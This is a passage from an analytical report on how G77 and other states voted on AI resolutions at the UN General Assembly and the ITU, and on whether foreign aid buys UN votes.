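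Its representative raised a "strong objection" and called the panel and the yearly dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026). She wanted the UN to keep to peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and not to "regulate or stifle" technologies on which economic and strategic competition will depend.

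The panel is to assess existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts each year, which is the second step on the scale. It has no regulatory power, so the American objection to UN authority over AI starts well below rules or inspections. The objection is also unrelated to what the panel might say about risk, since the panel had not yet said anything.

Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, regretted "that a vote has been called on such an important matter". It restated the group's wish for international frameworks that include developing countries fairly, and said that well-governed AI could improve public services, education and health. China, speaking separately, wanted the panel to treat capacity-building as a "core issue". Iran said developing countries must be heard. None of them is reported to have mentioned losing control of AI, though short speeches at an appointment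 are weak evidence of a government's concerns.

Cyprus, speaking for the EU and 15 other states, called on the experts to uphold the panel's scientific excellence and independence. The United Kingdom asked the experts to publish their rules for using evidence and handling disagreement.

The vote was 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The UN's account includes no reason for Paraguay's vote or Tunisia's abstention. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the expert Russia nominated, saying that he manages a leading state-owned bank and might have a conflict of interest.

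Only 121 of the 193 members voted, so 72 cast no vote, a figure the UN doesn't print. On the military AI text two months earlier, 16 cast no vote. Most of the 72 were probably G77 members. Leaving out Ukraine, 40 states outside the G77 welcomed the panel through the Cypriot statement, and the United Kingdom and Mexico welcomed it separately. If those 42 all voted yes, at most 75 of the 117 yes votes came from the G77. Adding Paraguay and Tunisia, at most 77 of the group's 133 voting members took part, so at least 56 did not.

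Some delegations may have missed the vote for the usual reasons, or because they saw an appointment as routine business. Others may have wanted the panel but preferred not to be seen voting against Washington. The published count does not show why any delegation was absent. Whatever the reasons, perhaps half the group's members supported a text that its chair had just called important.

### The Russian draft, November 2026

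Russia's text on AI came to the Second Committee in late November 2026. It would affirm the UN's role in bringing countries together to discuss non-military AI in development, and express support for the scientific panel and the yearly dialogue. Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН: Россия добилась принятия резолюции по ИИ* (2026) lists Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua as co-sponsors and describes 13 paragraphs, one of which calls for respect for human rights throughout an AI system's life cycle. Russia, having voted against all three weapons texts the year before, left out military AI.

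The committee approved the text by 79 votes to 57, by far the narrowest result in the table, although most of its provisions look easy for a developing country to accept.

Reports differ on the abstentions. Kommersant gives 42. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), citing the UN's press release, gives 47, but it also gives 47 abstentions for a trade text approved at the same time, so a copying error is possible. Turnout offers a check:

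| Text | Yes | No | Abstain | Total voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian draft, with 47 abstentions | 79 | 57 | 47 | 183 |
| Russian draft, with 42 abstentions | 79 | 57 | 42 | 178 |
| Trade and development | 134 | 3 | 47 | 184 |
| Sand and dust storms | 179 | 3 | 1 | 183 |

The figure of 47 makes turnout almost exactly the same as in the other two votes, so it is very probably right. The UN's list of roll calls will confirm or correct it. The equivalent for the previous session, the United Nations' *List of proposals contained in the report of the Second Committee* (2025), came out on 9 December.

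Most of the objections EconoTimes reports were about procedure. Ireland, for the EU, said the draft departed from an earlier commitment and tried to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before substantive discussions had taken place. That process is probably the review of the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 UN agreement on digital cooperation. According to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue*, the chairs of the second yearly dialogue, in New York in 2027, are to consult governments on priorities for AI governance and pass the result to the review. Adopting a resolution now would give Russia's wording an early advantage in that review.

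Canada, also speaking for Australia and New Zealand, said its objections were mainly procedural. The United Kingdom said the vote showed there was no consensus on the text. Japan, Norway, Switzerland and Paraguay also voted no, but EconoTimes does not give their reasons. The United States objected to the substance of the draft, saying it favoured particular technologies and approaches over others.

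Russia answered that the draft did not duplicate any existing process. Its deputy representative, Dmitry Chumakov, said supporters wanted to build their digital future without the diktat of certain countries and corporations, and accused Western states of using tricks to delay decisions. Cuba argued that developing countries needed a meaningful role in making AI and setting the rules for it. Mexico voted yes but asked states to respect the mandates the Assembly had already given the panel and the dialogue.

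Zambia's abstention is perhaps the most informative. Zambia said that nobody had secured the money for developing and least developed countries to take a meaningful part in the second dialogue. A government with this concern wants to be able to afford to take part in the UN's work on AI. It is neither hostile to that work nor waiting for Russia's lead.

The fact that the committee held a vote is weak evidence of how states view AI in particular. It voted on 12 of the 13 texts it approved in that batch, and on nine of 12 in another, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves 12 draft resolutions on development* (2026). This text stood out for its 57 votes against and its many abstentions.

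The plenary is due to take up the draft in December 2026. If the same states vote the same way, it will pass narrowly. It would fail if 22 of the abstainers or 11 of the supporters switched to no.

### How far the G77 voted together

The UN's press releases list the states that voted no or abstained, but not those that voted yes or were absent. These lists still considerably narrow the range of possible values for the G77's cohesion. This report uses the Draguljić and Anspach measure that counts abstentions as opposition and runs from 0, an even split, to 100.

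Six of the ten states that voted no or abstained on the military AI text of December 2025 belong to the G77: Burundi and North Korea voted no, and Argentina, Iran, Nicaragua and Saudi Arabia abstained. The other four are among the 60 states outside the group, so at most 56 of those 60 voted yes, and at least 111 of the 167 yes votes came from G77 members. If every member voted, 127 voted yes. Between 94.9% (111 of 117) and 95.5% (127 of 133) of the members that took part therefore voted yes, and cohesion was 90 or 91.

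The same steps work for the other texts with named votes, but applying them to the Russian draft requires assuming that the EU's 27 members and the eight other critics from outside the G77 all voted no.

| Text | G77 yes votes | G77 cohesion | All states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military AI, 2024 (committee) | 107–127 | 89–91 | 91 |
| Military AI, 2025 | 111–127 | 90–91 | 89 |
| Autonomous weapons, 2025 | 110–126 | 88–89 | 85 |
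| Scientific panel, 2026 | 59–117 | 93–97 | 93 |
| Russian draft, 2026 (committee) | 54–76 | 0–24 | 14 |

The last column applies the formula to all states that voted, which makes the G77's scores much less impressive. On military AI, the group was about as united as the whole Assembly, which includes the United States and Russia. The four lopsided votes in the table could equally reflect G77 discipline or 133 governments each thinking the text was harmless.

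The nuclear text might have been a better test, since it divided the Assembly more. But the UN's summary lists only the nine states that voted no, so the group's cohesion could have been anywhere from 14 to 93, depending on which 44 states abstained.

The G77 split on the Russian draft, as the vote count alone shows. Russia, Belarus and Mexico voted for it but are not members, so at most 76 of the 79 yes votes came from the group. At least 57 members did not vote for it. Under the assumption about the critics, at most 22 of those voted no, and only ten states in total were absent, so at least 25 G77 members abstained. Kommersant's lower count would change these figures slightly but not the conclusion.

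The split looks smaller if abstentions are left out, because cohesion on the Russian draft then jumps to somewhere between 42 and 97. Few of the many members that declined to back Russia seem to have wanted to defeat its draft.

### Whose text it is

At first sight, the votes fit the expectation that G77 members would vote together on texts the group negotiated and split on a text from a great power. Members that took part in the panel vote were almost unanimous, and the G77 had a common position in the negotiation that produced the panel. Members split on the Russian draft.

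The rest of the record fits less well. In 2024 the United States and China each sponsored an AI resolution and negotiated until nobody asked for a vote, so neither resolution divided the G77 in public. G77 members also voted overwhelmingly for resolutions from Austria, the Netherlands and South Korea, which are also outside the group. Russian sponsorship is not enough to drive developing countries away, since the December 2025 resolution promoting the Russian and Chinese draft treaty on weapons in space drew only five abstentions.

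A more likely explanation is that Russia forced a decision on who should steer the UN's work on AI, and when, before members had settled the question. Mexico and Zambia both raised versions of this issue but voted differently. The explanation is tentative because it rests on one vote, at a time when many governments are wary of anything Russia sponsors.

For a clause on loss of control, when the sponsor consults the G77 may then matter more than who the sponsor is. A sponsor that clears its wording with the group first could expect most of its members' votes, or adoption without a vote. A sponsor that submits a finished text and demands an answer should expect many members to abstain, even if they don't object to the content.

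### Clauses that went to a separate vote

In 2025 the Assembly held 27 votes on individual paragraphs of the three military texts about AI: 14 on military AI, 11 on autonomous weapons and two on nuclear command. The Assembly kept every paragraph, and no more than eight states voted against any of them.

The requests for votes came mainly from states that opposed the texts. The United States and Russia requested votes on military AI, autonomous weapons and nuclear command. Iran did so on the first two, Israel only on military AI, and the United Kingdom and France only on nuclear command. Iran is the only G77 member among them, so developing countries as a group have not used this procedure to remove anything from an AI text so far.

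No recorded vote shows how the G77 would treat a clause about people losing control of AI systems in general. Nothing in the UN's summaries suggests that any of the 27 paragraphs was about this, and the civilian texts, where such a clause would most naturally go, mostly passed without a vote.

Fewer states vote on a paragraph put to a separate vote than on the whole text. On the military AI text as a whole, 177 states voted, but only 157 voted on its tenth operative paragraph. The numbers were the same for the autonomous weapons text and its third operative paragraph. If a clause on loss of control were put to a separate vote, about twenty fewer states might vote on it, and organised opponents would then need fewer votes to remove it.

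The nuclear text came closest to a real test. Its opponents asked for separate votes on one preambular paragraph and the fourth operative paragraph, which passed by 104 to 7 and 104 to 8 respectively. They did not ask for a separate vote on the demand for human control. France, the United Kingdom and the United States had publicly promised in 2022 to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, so a vote against that paragraph would have been awkward to explain. They voted against the resolution as a whole instead.

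## Votes, elections and treaty signatures in the ITU

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) adopted a resolution on AI in October 2022, more than a year before the General Assembly adopted its first. It also writes treaties on radio frequencies and international telecommunications. Its members are the 193 UN member states and the Vatican, and each has one vote. The G77 therefore has 133 of the 194 votes, almost the same share as in the General Assembly.

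### How the ITU decides

ITU's *Virtual training on preparation of proposals for PP-26* (2026) describes the Plenipotentiary Conference as the union's highest policy-making body. It meets every four years to elect the leadership, settle strategic and financial plans, and revise the many resolutions that direct the organisation's work. A Council of 48 states governs between conferences. In spring 2026 the Council endorsed a draft strategic plan for the next conference (ITU, 2026). Separate assemblies for technical standards and for development pass their own resolutions.

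In the ITU, regional groups do most of the coordinating that the G77 does in the General Assembly. The six groups cover Africa, the Arab states, Asia-Pacific, Europe, the Americas and most of the former Soviet Union, and each tries to agree on common proposals before a conference opens. The Arab group coordinates the positions of 22 countries, according to the League of Arab States' *Arab Working Group for the Preparation of the ITU PP-26* (2026).

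European governments make joint proposals through CEPT, the European Conference of Postal and Telecommunications Administrations. CEPT (2026) defines a European common proposal as a "multi-country proposal", which governments join individually. CEPT (2022) attached a list of co-signatures to its proposals, and the African Telecommunication Union's *Proposals for the work of the Conference* (2026) include a similar table of endorsements. On most ITU business, these lists are the closest available record to a roll-call vote. They show only a proposal's supporters, and a state may be missing just because it was slow to reply.

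The groups also include states that often vote differently at the UN in New York. For the ITU's 2025 development conference, the Asia-Pacific Telecommunity (APT, 2025) listed 30 common proposals and the countries that led and assisted on each. China led eight, more than any other country, and Australia, a close American ally, assisted on five of those. Most of the proposals covered uncontroversial subjects, such as training centres and smart cities. Still, a Chinese proposal that reaches an ITU conference this way already has Western support, and the G77's members have spent the months beforehand preparing in several different regional groups.

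ITU conferences normally settle texts by consensus. When they can't, the ITU's general rules make it harder than in the General Assembly to get a vote that records how each delegation voted. Delegates ordinarily vote by show of hands, which produces only totals. A roll call usually requires a request from two delegations, compared with one in the Assembly, and any five can insist on a secret ballot instead. ITU's *Collection of the basic texts adopted by the Plenipotentiary Conference 2023* (2023) contains these rules and a separate chapter on elections, which are always by secret ballot.

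Objectors also have less reason to force a vote, because they can opt out later. A conference ends with the signing of its Final Acts, the document containing the texts it adopted. A delegation can sign, sign with a reservation that rejects particular provisions, or decline to sign. Treaty changes must then be ratified, but resolutions need no ratification because they direct the organisation, not its members.

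### Dubai, 2012

The clearest public split in the ITU came in December 2012, at the World Conference on International Telecommunications in Dubai. Governments were revising the International Telecommunication Regulations, a 1988 treaty that covers carrying calls and data across borders and predates the public internet. Russia, China and several Arab states circulated and then withdrew a text that would have given governments equal rights to manage the internet, including its names and addresses. Some African and Arab governments wanted internet companies to pay the networks that carried their traffic.

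Neither idea got into the final draft. What remained was an article on network security, another on unsolicited bulk messages, and a non-binding resolution that gave the ITU a part in discussions about the internet. The United States and its allies objected even to these milder provisions. They argued that governments could use a rule against spam to justify inspecting content, and that the treaty should not cover the internet.

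In the early hours of 13 December, the conference chairman, Mohamed Nasser Al Ghanim, asked delegations to raise their cards so that he could gauge support for the internet resolution. He then declared it adopted. When a delegate asked whether that had been a vote, he said no. That evening the conference argued over a sentence in the treaty's preamble recognising states' right of access to international telecommunication services. The sentence appealed to countries under sanctions, such as Cuba and Sudan. Iran called for a vote, and the sentence passed by 77 to 33, with 8 abstentions. Shortly afterwards, the United States announced that it would not sign the treaty.

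On 14 December, 89 states signed and 55 others entitled to sign did not. Some of the 55 said they had to consult their capitals first, so not all were refusing on principle. The lists of names allow a rough breakdown by current membership of the G77 and 2012 membership of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

| Group | Signed | Did not sign | Share that signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All states entitled to sign | 89 | 55 | 62% |
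| G77 and China | about 80 | 11 | about 88% |
| OECD | 3 | 30 | 9% |

The G77 scores about 76 on the cohesion measure that counts abstention as opposition, while the whole membership scores 24. This is much better evidence of a real bloc than the AI votes in the General Assembly, where the group was hardly more united than other countries. Here most developing countries took a side that most rich ones rejected, in a dispute over who should govern a digital technology.

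The eleven exceptions were Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica, the Gambia, India, Kenya, Malawi, the Marshall Islands, Mongolia, Peru and the Philippines. India's absence matters most for AI because of its size and technology industry.

OECD membership predicts very well which states signed. Mexico, South Korea and Turkey were the only OECD members that did, and no EU member signed. Democracy is a weaker predictor, since Brazil, South Africa, Ghana, Botswana and Uruguay all signed alongside Russia, China and Saudi Arabia. In 2014 the researchers Tim Maurer and Robert Morgus started from the signatures to identify 30 "swing states" in internet governance, whose positions they thought might still change. Wealth, democracy and friendship with the United States are so closely correlated among these 144 states that it is impossible to tell from the list alone which of them explains the decision.

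The majority adopted its treaty, but the countries it most wanted to bind did not join. The new regulations took effect in 2015 among the states that accepted them, and the 1988 version still governs relations with the rest.

The dispute continues. Two days before the 2026 conference opened in Doha, a group of African countries filed an amendment on how the ITU reviews the regulations, according to CircleID's *ITU Meeting in Doha to Consider Proposals Affecting Global Internet Governance*. Some governments wanted to reopen treaty negotiations there, and others wanted to end the reviews.

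### What secret ballots show

In September 2022, seven months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, ITU members elected Doreen Bogdan-Martin, an American who ran the union's development bureau, as secretary-general. She won 139 of the 172 votes, and her only opponent, Rashid Ismailov of Russia, won 25. Global Partners Digital's *Key takeaways from the 2022 ITU Plenipotentiary* (2022) concluded that there had been "no contest".

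Nobody outside the delegations knows who voted for whom, but the totals imply that at least 80 of Bogdan-Martin's votes came from countries in today's G77. The ITU then had 193 members, including 60 outside that group, and the minimum of 80 assumes that all 60 except Russia chose her. Ten years earlier in Dubai, about as many G77 members had signed a treaty that Russia supported and the United States rejected. One possible reason for the difference is the war in Ukraine. Another is that Bogdan-Martin had spent four years running the ITU bureau that most helps poorer countries, and members could vote for her without endorsing American internet policy.

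Doreen Bogdan-Martin won again in Doha in November 2026, with 164 of 173 votes, according to Pham's *ITU re-elects Doreen Bogdan-Martin for second term as secretary-general*. Her share rose from 81% to 95%, but this time she had no opponent. The result shows that very few governments wanted to make a point of withholding their vote from an American, though it isn't evidence that support for the United States had grown.

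The election for director of the development bureau is better evidence about blocs. *ITU Shatters Glass Ceiling* (Alexander, 2026) reports that Estonia's Nele Leosk beat the incumbent, Cosmas Zavazava of Zimbabwe. The G77 could have kept Zavazava in office by itself if its members had voted together. If as many states voted as for secretary-general, a majority was 87. Only 61 members are outside the G77, so at least 26 of the group's members must have chosen a European over a sitting African director for the post that matters most to developing countries.

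Alexander, who used to handle internet governance for the US government, also notes that no African won any of the top posts and that the elections shut Russia out, while China won seats on both the Council and the board that interprets the radio rules. She attributes Russia's exclusion to the invasion. That is plausible, but governments don't give reasons on their ballots, and they routinely trade support for a candidate in one agency for support for another candidate elsewhere.

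Europe was not fully united either. *European Preparations for PP-26* (Mattsson and von der Emden, 2026) listed both a French and a German candidate for director of the radio bureau.

A secret ballot makes group discipline hard to enforce, because nobody can check whether a government kept its promise to vote with a bloc, a patron or a rival candidate. If five delegations asked for a secret ballot on an AI clause, G77 members who privately wanted rules on loss of control could vote for them without their bloc knowing, and members who had publicly promised to support such rules could vote against them.

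### Resolution 214

The ITU's main text on AI is *Resolution 214* (2022), which the Plenipotentiary Conference adopted in Bucharest. It directs the ITU to continue its work on AI "related to telecommunications/ICTs" (information and communication technologies). In practice, this means using AI to make networks more efficient and building networks good enough to run AI. The resolution also calls for information-sharing and capacity-building, particularly for developing countries, and for a yearly report to the Council on what the ITU has done.

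The resolution contains no catastrophic-risk provision and falls below the first step of the five-step scale. The words "risk", "safety" and "control" do not appear in it, and the closest it comes to a warning is a remark that AI brings "both opportunities and challenges". The yearly report does not count as assessment, the second step, because it covers the ITU's own activities and not the dangers of AI.

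Developing countries are not an obvious cause of that, because the drafts came from Europe and North America. The European proposal, CEPT's *Draft new Resolution [EUR-2]* (2022), linked AI to the UN's development goals in its title. Canada and the United States' *Draft new Resolution [CAN/USA-1]* (2022) followed four weeks later, and the conference adopted its plainer title. ITU staff then merged the proposals in a paper that ITU's *Consolidated proposals for new Resolution on Artificial Intelligence* (2022) lists under limited distribution, so outsiders can see the drafts and the result but not the bargaining in between.

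Language closer to risk appeared later, in an Asia-Pacific group proposal for ITU standards work "to ensure Artificial Intelligence safety and trustworthiness" in telecommunications. According to APT's *New Res (AI)*, China led the proposal, with India, Malaysia and Iran assisting. It appears to have been for the standardization assembly that met in New Delhi in October 2024, where Australia, Canada and the United States' *Draft new Resolution [AUS/CAN/USA-AI]* (2024) was a rival text with no mention of safety in its title. The assembly adopted ITU's *Resolution 101* (2024) under almost the same title as the rival text.

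Four countries that belong to the G77 or negotiate with it put safety in the title of their resolution, while three rich countries left it out of theirs. Australia, which belongs to the Asia-Pacific group, filed with its allies instead. If a G77 majority were the main obstacle to safety language, one would expect the opposite pattern in the titles. However, a title is only part of a resolution, and safety in telecommunications is very different from losing control of AI systems.

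Developing countries have had the most success in the ITU when pushing for practical help. ITU's *WTDC 25 Provisional Final Report* (2025) records that African governments met in Nairobi before the 2025 development conference and asked for study topics that reflected AI and affordability. At the conference, Egypt proposed a resolution on technical assistance and capacity-building for AI. MEA Tech Watch's *Egypt Leads Adoption of UN Resolution on AI in Telecom Development* reports that agreement took more than ten days and 12 formal sessions, during which Egypt answered objections from regional groups and individual countries. ITU's *New resolution on AI Technologies in Telecommunication Development* (2025) shows that a revised draft replaced the first within a day. The conference then adopted the resolution by consensus.

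### Doha, November 2026

The union's 22nd Plenipotentiary Conference ran from 9 to 27 November 2026, the dates announced in ITU's *Introduction to PP-26* (2025). Governments filed six proposals to revise Resolution 214, on artificial intelligence. Anthony Rutkowski, a consultant who wants to keep the existing resolution, listed them a week before the conference opened in CircleID's *Maintaining the ITU “Artificial Intelligence” Resolution*.

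| Proposed by | Reported content |
|---|---|
| United States | Replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence"; remove references to shared concerns; bar ITU work supporting AI governance, regulation and ethics |
| African Telecommunication Union | "Modest" changes |
| CEPT (Europe) | "Modest" changes |
| Australia | "Modest" changes |
| China, India and Viet Nam | "Modest" changes |
| Arab states | "Modest" changes |

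Rutkowski calls the five proposals "modest", though they may differ a good deal from one another. Asia-Pacific had united behind a Chinese-led text on AI safety, but it submitted no common proposal here. Australia filed alone, and three of the region's largest developing countries filed together. China and India, which often disagree, were on the same side.

The American proposal is peculiar because Resolution 214 never mentions governance, regulation or ethics. The proposal seems to be aimed at what the ITU has since done in the resolution's name. ITU's *Report on PP Resolution 214 (Bucharest, 2022)*, which the secretary-general sent to the Council in 2026, groups the union's AI work under three headings, including "Standards and Policy", and notes a request for more money. The United States had objected to the UN's scientific panel on similar grounds in February.

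"Super intelligence" usually means AI far more capable than people, the kind that raises worries about loss of control. Putting the term into a UN text would not in itself recognise that danger, and the proposal's bar on governance and regulation would rule out common standards, prohibitions and inspections in the ITU, which are the third, fourth and fifth steps of the scale. Depending on how officials read it, the bar could also rule out a study of the risks.

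In its *Proposals for the work of the Conference*, the United States asked for no change to the ITU's treaties, the Constitution and Convention, and argued that members could change policy more efficiently by revising resolutions. A resolution is also easier to reverse at the next conference.

*Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies* (Gibson, 2026) lists the priorities for the union that governments agreed on by consensus. On AI, they agreed to promote its "secure and interoperable use", support international AI standards and best practices for more efficient and resilient networks, and help developing countries build skills. Two days before the conference closed, a General Assembly committee had split 79 to 57 over the Russian draft on AI governance, according to EconoTimes. Many of the same governments took part in both meetings. The ITU's narrower subject must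 explain some of the difference, and its habit of avoiding recorded votes probably explains some too.

Of the 179 states that attended, 158 signed the Final Acts, according to CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards*. That is 88%, compared with 62% of those entitled to sign in Dubai. The 21 attending states that did not sign were not necessarily protesting, since delegations also leave early or lack the authority to sign.

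The final wording of the revised AI resolution is not public. The ITU posted the provisional Final Acts on 27 November, but only authorised users can open them. The published priorities still refer to "AI" and to international AI standards, which suggests that the United States did not get everything it asked for. But a press summary would probably use the term "AI" anyway, and standards for efficient networks could coexist with a ban on governance work.

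Based on what is public, the new text belongs below the first step, like the old one. The word "secure" does not identify any danger from AI itself, and the standards concern how well networks run, not how capable or controllable a system is. The full text could change this placement in either direction. If it includes the American ban, the ITU will have no mandate for work on controlling advanced AI until its members meet again in 2030, and the United States, not the G77, will have blocked such work.

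## Whether aid changes votes

Many G77 governments receive American aid or Chinese loans, and the United States and China both have strong views on how the UN should handle AI. Aid-linked voting is voting that changes because a donor gives, promises or withdraws aid. If it is common, votes on AI are weaker evidence of what developing countries want, and a rich state could use aid to keep or remove a clause on loss of control. Researchers have looked for aid-linked voting since the 1960s. Their results conflict, mostly because it is hard to tell whether aid changed a government's vote or the government already agreed with the donor.

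### Friends get aid anyway

Suppose a country receives a lot of American aid and often votes with the United States. Washington may have bought those votes. It may also just give more to governments it likes, which would have voted the same way for nothing. The simplest regression cannot separate the two:

Agreement = α + β × ln(Aid) + γ × X + e

Agreement is how often a country votes with the donor in a given year, Aid is the amount it received the year before, and X stands for other possible influences, such as income and trade. If β were 0.02, a doubling of aid would go with a rise in agreement of about 1.4 percentage points. But β would also be positive if aid changed no votes and donors simply gave more to countries that already voted with them.

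The bias can also run the other way, because a donor trying to win votes has little reason to pay countries that already support it. *Yet another look at vote buying in the UN General Assembly* (Chiou, Hug and Høyland, 2020) summarises a 2018 study by Woo and Chung, which found that after the Cold War countries tended to get more American aid when they moved away from the United States. If the aid then stopped them drifting further, it worked, but the raw data would still show aid going to countries that vote against the United States.

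Researchers have three main ways to separate the effect of aid from other influences on votes. One is to add fixed effects, a separate constant for each country and each year. The country constants account for anything permanent about a relationship, such as an old alliance, and the year constants account for whatever affected every country at once. The regression then tests whether a country votes differently in years when it gets more aid than usual. The estimate is still misleading if something else that affects votes changes at the same time. For example, a new pro-American president may bring both more aid and friendlier votes.

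An instrument deals with that problem, if one can be found. It is something that changes how much aid a country gets but has no other route to its votes. The estimate is then a ratio:

β = (effect of the instrument on agreement) / (effect of the instrument on aid)

If a windfall in the donor's budget raised aid by 10% and agreement by half a percentage point, the estimate would be that each extra 10% of aid raises agreement by half a point. This holds only if the windfall affects votes through aid and by no other route, which nobody can fully test. Woo and Chung used events in the Middle East as an instrument, but Chiou and colleagues doubt that this resolves the problem. A war there can change American aid budgets, but it also changes what the Assembly votes on.

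The third way is to look at moments when a country's vote suddenly becomes more valuable for reasons unrelated to its ties with other countries, which happens every year on the Security Council.

### What a Security Council seat is worth

Ten of the Council's fifteen members serve two-year terms and cannot stand for immediate re-election. Their votes matter for two years and then stop mattering. Kuziemko and Werker (2006), in *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?*, used this to study American aid to developing countries from 1946 to 2001, with 5,425 observations of one country in one year. Leaving out some regional trends, their equation was:

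ln(Aid) = α + β × Seat + γ × X + country constant + year constant + e

Seat is 1 while a country is on the Security Council and 0 otherwise. Its estimated coefficient, β, is 0.466, which means a 59% rise in aid (e^0.466 ≈ 1.59). The average country in the data got about $26 million a year in 1996 dollars, so a seat was worth very roughly $16 million a year in extra aid.

The estimate has a standard error of 0.239, which gives a wide 95% range, from no effect to a rise of about 155%. The evidence for the 8% rise that Kuziemko and Werker report in aid from UN agencies is weaker still, because the standard error is larger than the estimate. Their results become much more convincing when they group the years by how often the *New York Times* mentioned the Security Council.

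| Year's importance | Change in US aid | Change in UN aid |
|---|---|---|
| Low | −8% | −10% |
| Medium | +54% | −6% |
| High | +169% | +53% |

Only the two figures in the bottom row are statistically distinguishable from zero. A country can't know years ahead that a war will break out during its term, so whether it serves at an important time is close to random. Aid was no higher than usual in the year before a country's election to the Council, rose in the election year, peaked in the second year of service and then fell back. If membership had merely drawn attention to a country's poverty, the extra aid would probably have lasted longer.

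This is good evidence that the United States pays for something, but weaker evidence that anybody's vote changed, because Kuziemko and Werker measured aid and not votes. Later research linked the money to voting. Temporary members that sided with the United States got more than those that didn't. Allies got the extra money through American aid, and other countries got it through the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund. Heraty and Kilby, in *Understanding Vote Switching in the UN*, also credit Alexander and Rooney (2019) with showing that the United States has bought Security Council votes with bilateral aid.

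Not every crisis shows the pattern. *U.S. Power Politics and the United Nations*, a case study of the break-up of Yugoslavia, found no evidence that the United States used bilateral aid to buy Council votes, though some indicators suggested that it used aid through international bodies. Yemen refused to support the use of force against Iraq despite the threat of losing American aid, and the United States cut its aid in response.

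A price per vote estimated from the Security Council is probably far too high for the General Assembly. The Council can authorise a war, and a resolution needs nine of its fifteen votes. An Assembly resolution on AI is a recommendation on which 193 states can vote.

### The votes Washington calls important

Since 1983, the US Congress has required the State Department to report how other countries vote, and each year the department names a set of "important votes" in the Assembly. Carter and Stone (2014), in *Democracy and Multilateralism*, write that the aid agency USAID had to consider countries' records on these votes when disbursing aid, and they call vote-buying official policy. Schaefer and Kim (2018), in *The U.S. Should Employ Foreign Aid in Support of U.S. Policy*, favor a much tighter link between aid and votes, but say that Congress rescinded the direct link in 1990 and that no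 administration ever applied it systematically. The two accounts differ on the law, but under both, officials are free to take votes into account.

The State Department's list of important votes is a sensible place to look for votes bought with aid. The Center for Global Development, a Washington think tank, points out that the United States has little at stake in many Assembly votes and that pressuring other countries uses up money and goodwill. In Carter and Stone's data, human rights made up almost a quarter of the important votes, and Israel and Palestine more than 15%. Adding an AI resolution to the list would be an early sign that Washington was prepared to use some money or goodwill to influence votes on AI.

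Carter and Stone studied 14,337 votes by 136 countries on listed resolutions, matched with aid from 1985 to 2001. They modelled each vote as a two-move game in which the recipient votes with or against the United States, guessing how it will respond, and the United States then decides whether to reward or punish the recipient. They counted aid as a reward only if it was far above the amount forecast from past aid and current commitments, and as a punishment only if it was far below. By this strict test, the United States punished 4.6% of votes against it and rewarded 7% of votes in its favour.

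Democracies supported the American position 41% of the time and other countries 29%. Carter and Stone conclude that poor democracies vote with Washington more often because its threats and promises to them are more believable, not because they share its values. They actually like American positions less than autocracies do. Congress dislikes giving dictators extra money, and Washington has a lot to lose by cutting off an autocrat who hosts a military base. Pakistan fits this account, since Washington rewarded or punished it in nine of its eleven years as a democracy but in only one of its seven years as an autocracy.

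Carter and Stone's model also provides evidence that American aid influences voting across the sample as a whole. However, every important resolution in the sample passed comfortably regardless, and nothing in their data shows that aid decided an outcome. They think Washington used aid to win support so that it would look less isolated.

Chiou and colleagues reran Carter and Stone's analysis and got different results. They object that the model assumes nothing outside the game and its included variables affects both the recipient's vote and the American response. Suppose a quarrel over a military base leads a government to vote against the United States and also leads the United States to cut its aid. The model would count the cut as punishment for the vote. When Chiou and colleagues allowed for such hidden links, democracies no longer looked clearly more susceptible to American punishment.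 They also point out that the game doesn't allow the United States to increase aid to a country that has just voted against it, although such increases were fairly common in their own version of the data. Because their paper is an unfinished conference draft, it gives reason to distrust Carter and Stone's exact numbers but doesn't refute their analysis.

In *Does US Aid Buy UN General Assembly Votes?* (2008), Dreher, Nunnenkamp and Thiele used data on 143 countries from 1973 to 2002 to test which categories of American aid bought votes. They found strong evidence that aid did buy votes, and that general budget support and untied grants accounted for most of the effect. That makes sense if aid works by buying leaders' support, because a government can spend such money as it likes, whereas aid for a clinic has to go toward the clinic.

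In the same study, Dreher and colleagues repeated the analysis for the other G7 donors (Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy and Japan) and found no comparable pattern. Some of these countries have given a great deal of aid, so generosity alone doesn't seem to win votes. A European government that sponsored a clause on loss of control should probably not expect its aid budget to get the clause adopted.

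Older work on the United States is mixed as well. Carter and Stone cite a 1991 study by Kegley and Hook that found little sign that explicitly linking aid to votes in the 1980s changed how countries voted. Schaefer and Kim (2024), in *Use U.S. Aid to Increase Support in the United Nations*, complain that the largest recipients of American aid vote against the United States most of the time. Aid might still have changed some votes, since a country that votes against Washington 70% of the time might have done so 75% of the time without it. But the voting record does rule out the idea that aid recipients simply vote as they are told.

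The most public test came in December 2017, before a General Assembly vote on the American recognition of Jerusalem as Israel's capital. President Trump threatened to cut off billions of dollars in aid, and his ambassador, Nikki Haley, wrote to almost every member to say she would be "taking names", according to The Week's *Donald Trump threatens to withhold aid over UN Jerusalem vote*. The resolution passed by 128 to 9, with 35 abstentions and 21 states not voting. Some of the 56 states that abstained or did not vote may well have responded to the threat. But it fell far short of changing the result, on a subject where most governments had long-held positions.

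Few governments have long-held positions on who should control advanced AI systems, so it should take less aid to change their votes on this than on issues where their positions are settled. *Why do state change positions in the United Nations General Assembly?* found that aid-dependent states change their votes on repeated resolutions more often. It also found that poor and small states do so because they lack the staff to form a view on everything, and settle on one only later. The effects of aid and short staffing are hard to separate, because the states that depend most on aid tend to have the smallest missions.

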